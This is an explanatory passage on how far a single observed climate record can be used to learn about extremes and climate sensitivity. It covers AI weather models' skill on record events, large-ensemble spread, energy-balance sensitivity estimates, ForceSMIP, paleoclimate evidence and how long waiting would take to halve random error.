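Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. This may be because FGN learned mostly from ERA5, which also underestimates them.

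None of this shows that AI can forecast an event stronger than any in its training data. A record high temperature in London may be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, which is also in the training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a model could forecast stronger events in 2025 by removing all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its training data. The model then failed to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some of the strong storms there, apparently from what it had learned from other basins.

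The evidence suggests that AI models can forecast record-breaking local weather well, especially temperatures, when similar weather has happened elsewhere. Physics models are still the safer choice for weather with no precedent anywhere, although their formulas for clouds and turbulence also rely on past observations.

### One climate history

Climate scientists want to separate the changes that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause from internal variability, which is fluctuations like El Niño that the climate produces by itself. With a model, they can run the same century many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a large ensemble. The average of the runs shows the effect of the outside influences, and the scatter shows the internal variability.

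The runs can differ widely, and the real world's record is like one of them. In 2016 Clara Deser and colleagues examined 50-year trends in North American winter temperatures in one such ensemble. Averaged across the runs, most of the continent warmed by 1 to 2 °C, but in individual runs large regions cooled by that much or warmed by more than 4 °C.

This also limits estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One way to estimate it uses the Earth's energy balance:

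R = F + λT

F is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, T is the warming so far, and R is the remaining imbalance. λ is negative and measures how much more energy the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. For example, if F is 2 watts per square meter, T is 1 °C and R is 0.6 watts per square meter, then λ is −1.4. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square meter, so the climate sensitivity would be 3.9/1.4, or 2.8 °C.

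Dessler, Mauritsen and Stevens (2018), in *The influence of internal variability on Earth's energy balance framework*, applied this method to 100 runs of one climate model covering 1850 to 2005. The physics was the same in every run, yet the estimates ranged from 2.1 to 3.9 °C. The model's sensitivity, measured directly in a nearly identical version, was 2.9 °C. The estimates differed because the energy loss depends on where the warming happens as well as how much. The historical record contains only one pattern of warming, so an estimate based on it would be imprecise "even with perfect observations".

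A better method can remove some of the scatter. Dessler and colleagues first compared the averages of the first and last ten years. Using 20-year averages instead cut the range of λ from 0.87 to 0.48, but averages longer than 20 years did not help further.

Machine learning has a similar limit. In *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)*, Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026) compare 30 methods, submitted by research groups, for finding the effect of outside influences in a single climate history. Many kinds of method did well on simulated histories, including ones from climate models they had not been trained on. But methods that did about equally well in those tests gave widely different answers for the real Earth. Nobody can check which answer is right, because that would require averaging the histories of many real Earths, and there is only one.

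### Substitutes for a second Earth

Ancient climates provide real additional samples. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the carbon dioxide level was about a third lower than before the Industrial Revolution, and the world was several degrees colder. Researchers can use these differences to estimate climate sensitivity, but they have to infer old temperatures from evidence such as fossil shells and ice cores, and allow for ice sheets that no longer exist. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined ancient climates with the historical record and studies of individual processes, and concluded that the sensitivity was probably between 2.6 and 3.9 °C.

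Old evidence can also help scientists study rare events. A thousand-year record of tree rings should contain about ten once-in-a-century droughts, though cold, insects or disease can also cause narrow rings.

Other planets are independent samples, but usually not of the process scientists want to study. Venus and Mars let scientists test whether their equations for radiation and winds work under very different conditions, but provide little evidence about how much the Earth's climate fluctuates by itself. Observations of many Earth-like planets would help more with general questions, such as how often such planets stay habitable.

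An ensemble of simulations reflects only the assumptions built into its model. A thousand runs of a climate model show precisely what that model implies, but more runs would not correct an error in how it represents clouds. Simulated storms have the same limit. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west toward the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners can prepare for such a storm, but the simulation doesn't show how likely it is.

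### How long waiting would take

Waiting will not remove cosmic variance. Light from more distant regions will reach us over billions of years, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much more we can ever see.

The Earth's record is still growing, and the effect of greenhouse gases is becoming easier to see in it. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026). If internal variability shifts a measured temperature change by 0.1 °C, the error is 20% when the warming is 0.5 °C and 7% when it is 1.37 °C. But scientists get this better estimate only after the warming has happened.

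The table gives rough waiting times for halving the random error, assuming that the measurements continue unchanged and that separate years are independent.

| Question | Present record | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the microwave background at ℓ = 2 | One sky | Waiting is not enough |
| Frequency of a rare storm at one place | 86 years | 258 years |
| Size of a steady climate trend | 50 years | 29 years |
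| How well AI forecasts record heat | One year | 3 years |

The trend takes less time than the storm because a longer record adds measurements and also gives the trend more time to build up. The forecasting question is the quickest because record-breaking events happen somewhere in the world every year. The storm will probably take longer than 258 years, because the climate will change in the meantime and the early part of the record will no longer describe the same risk.
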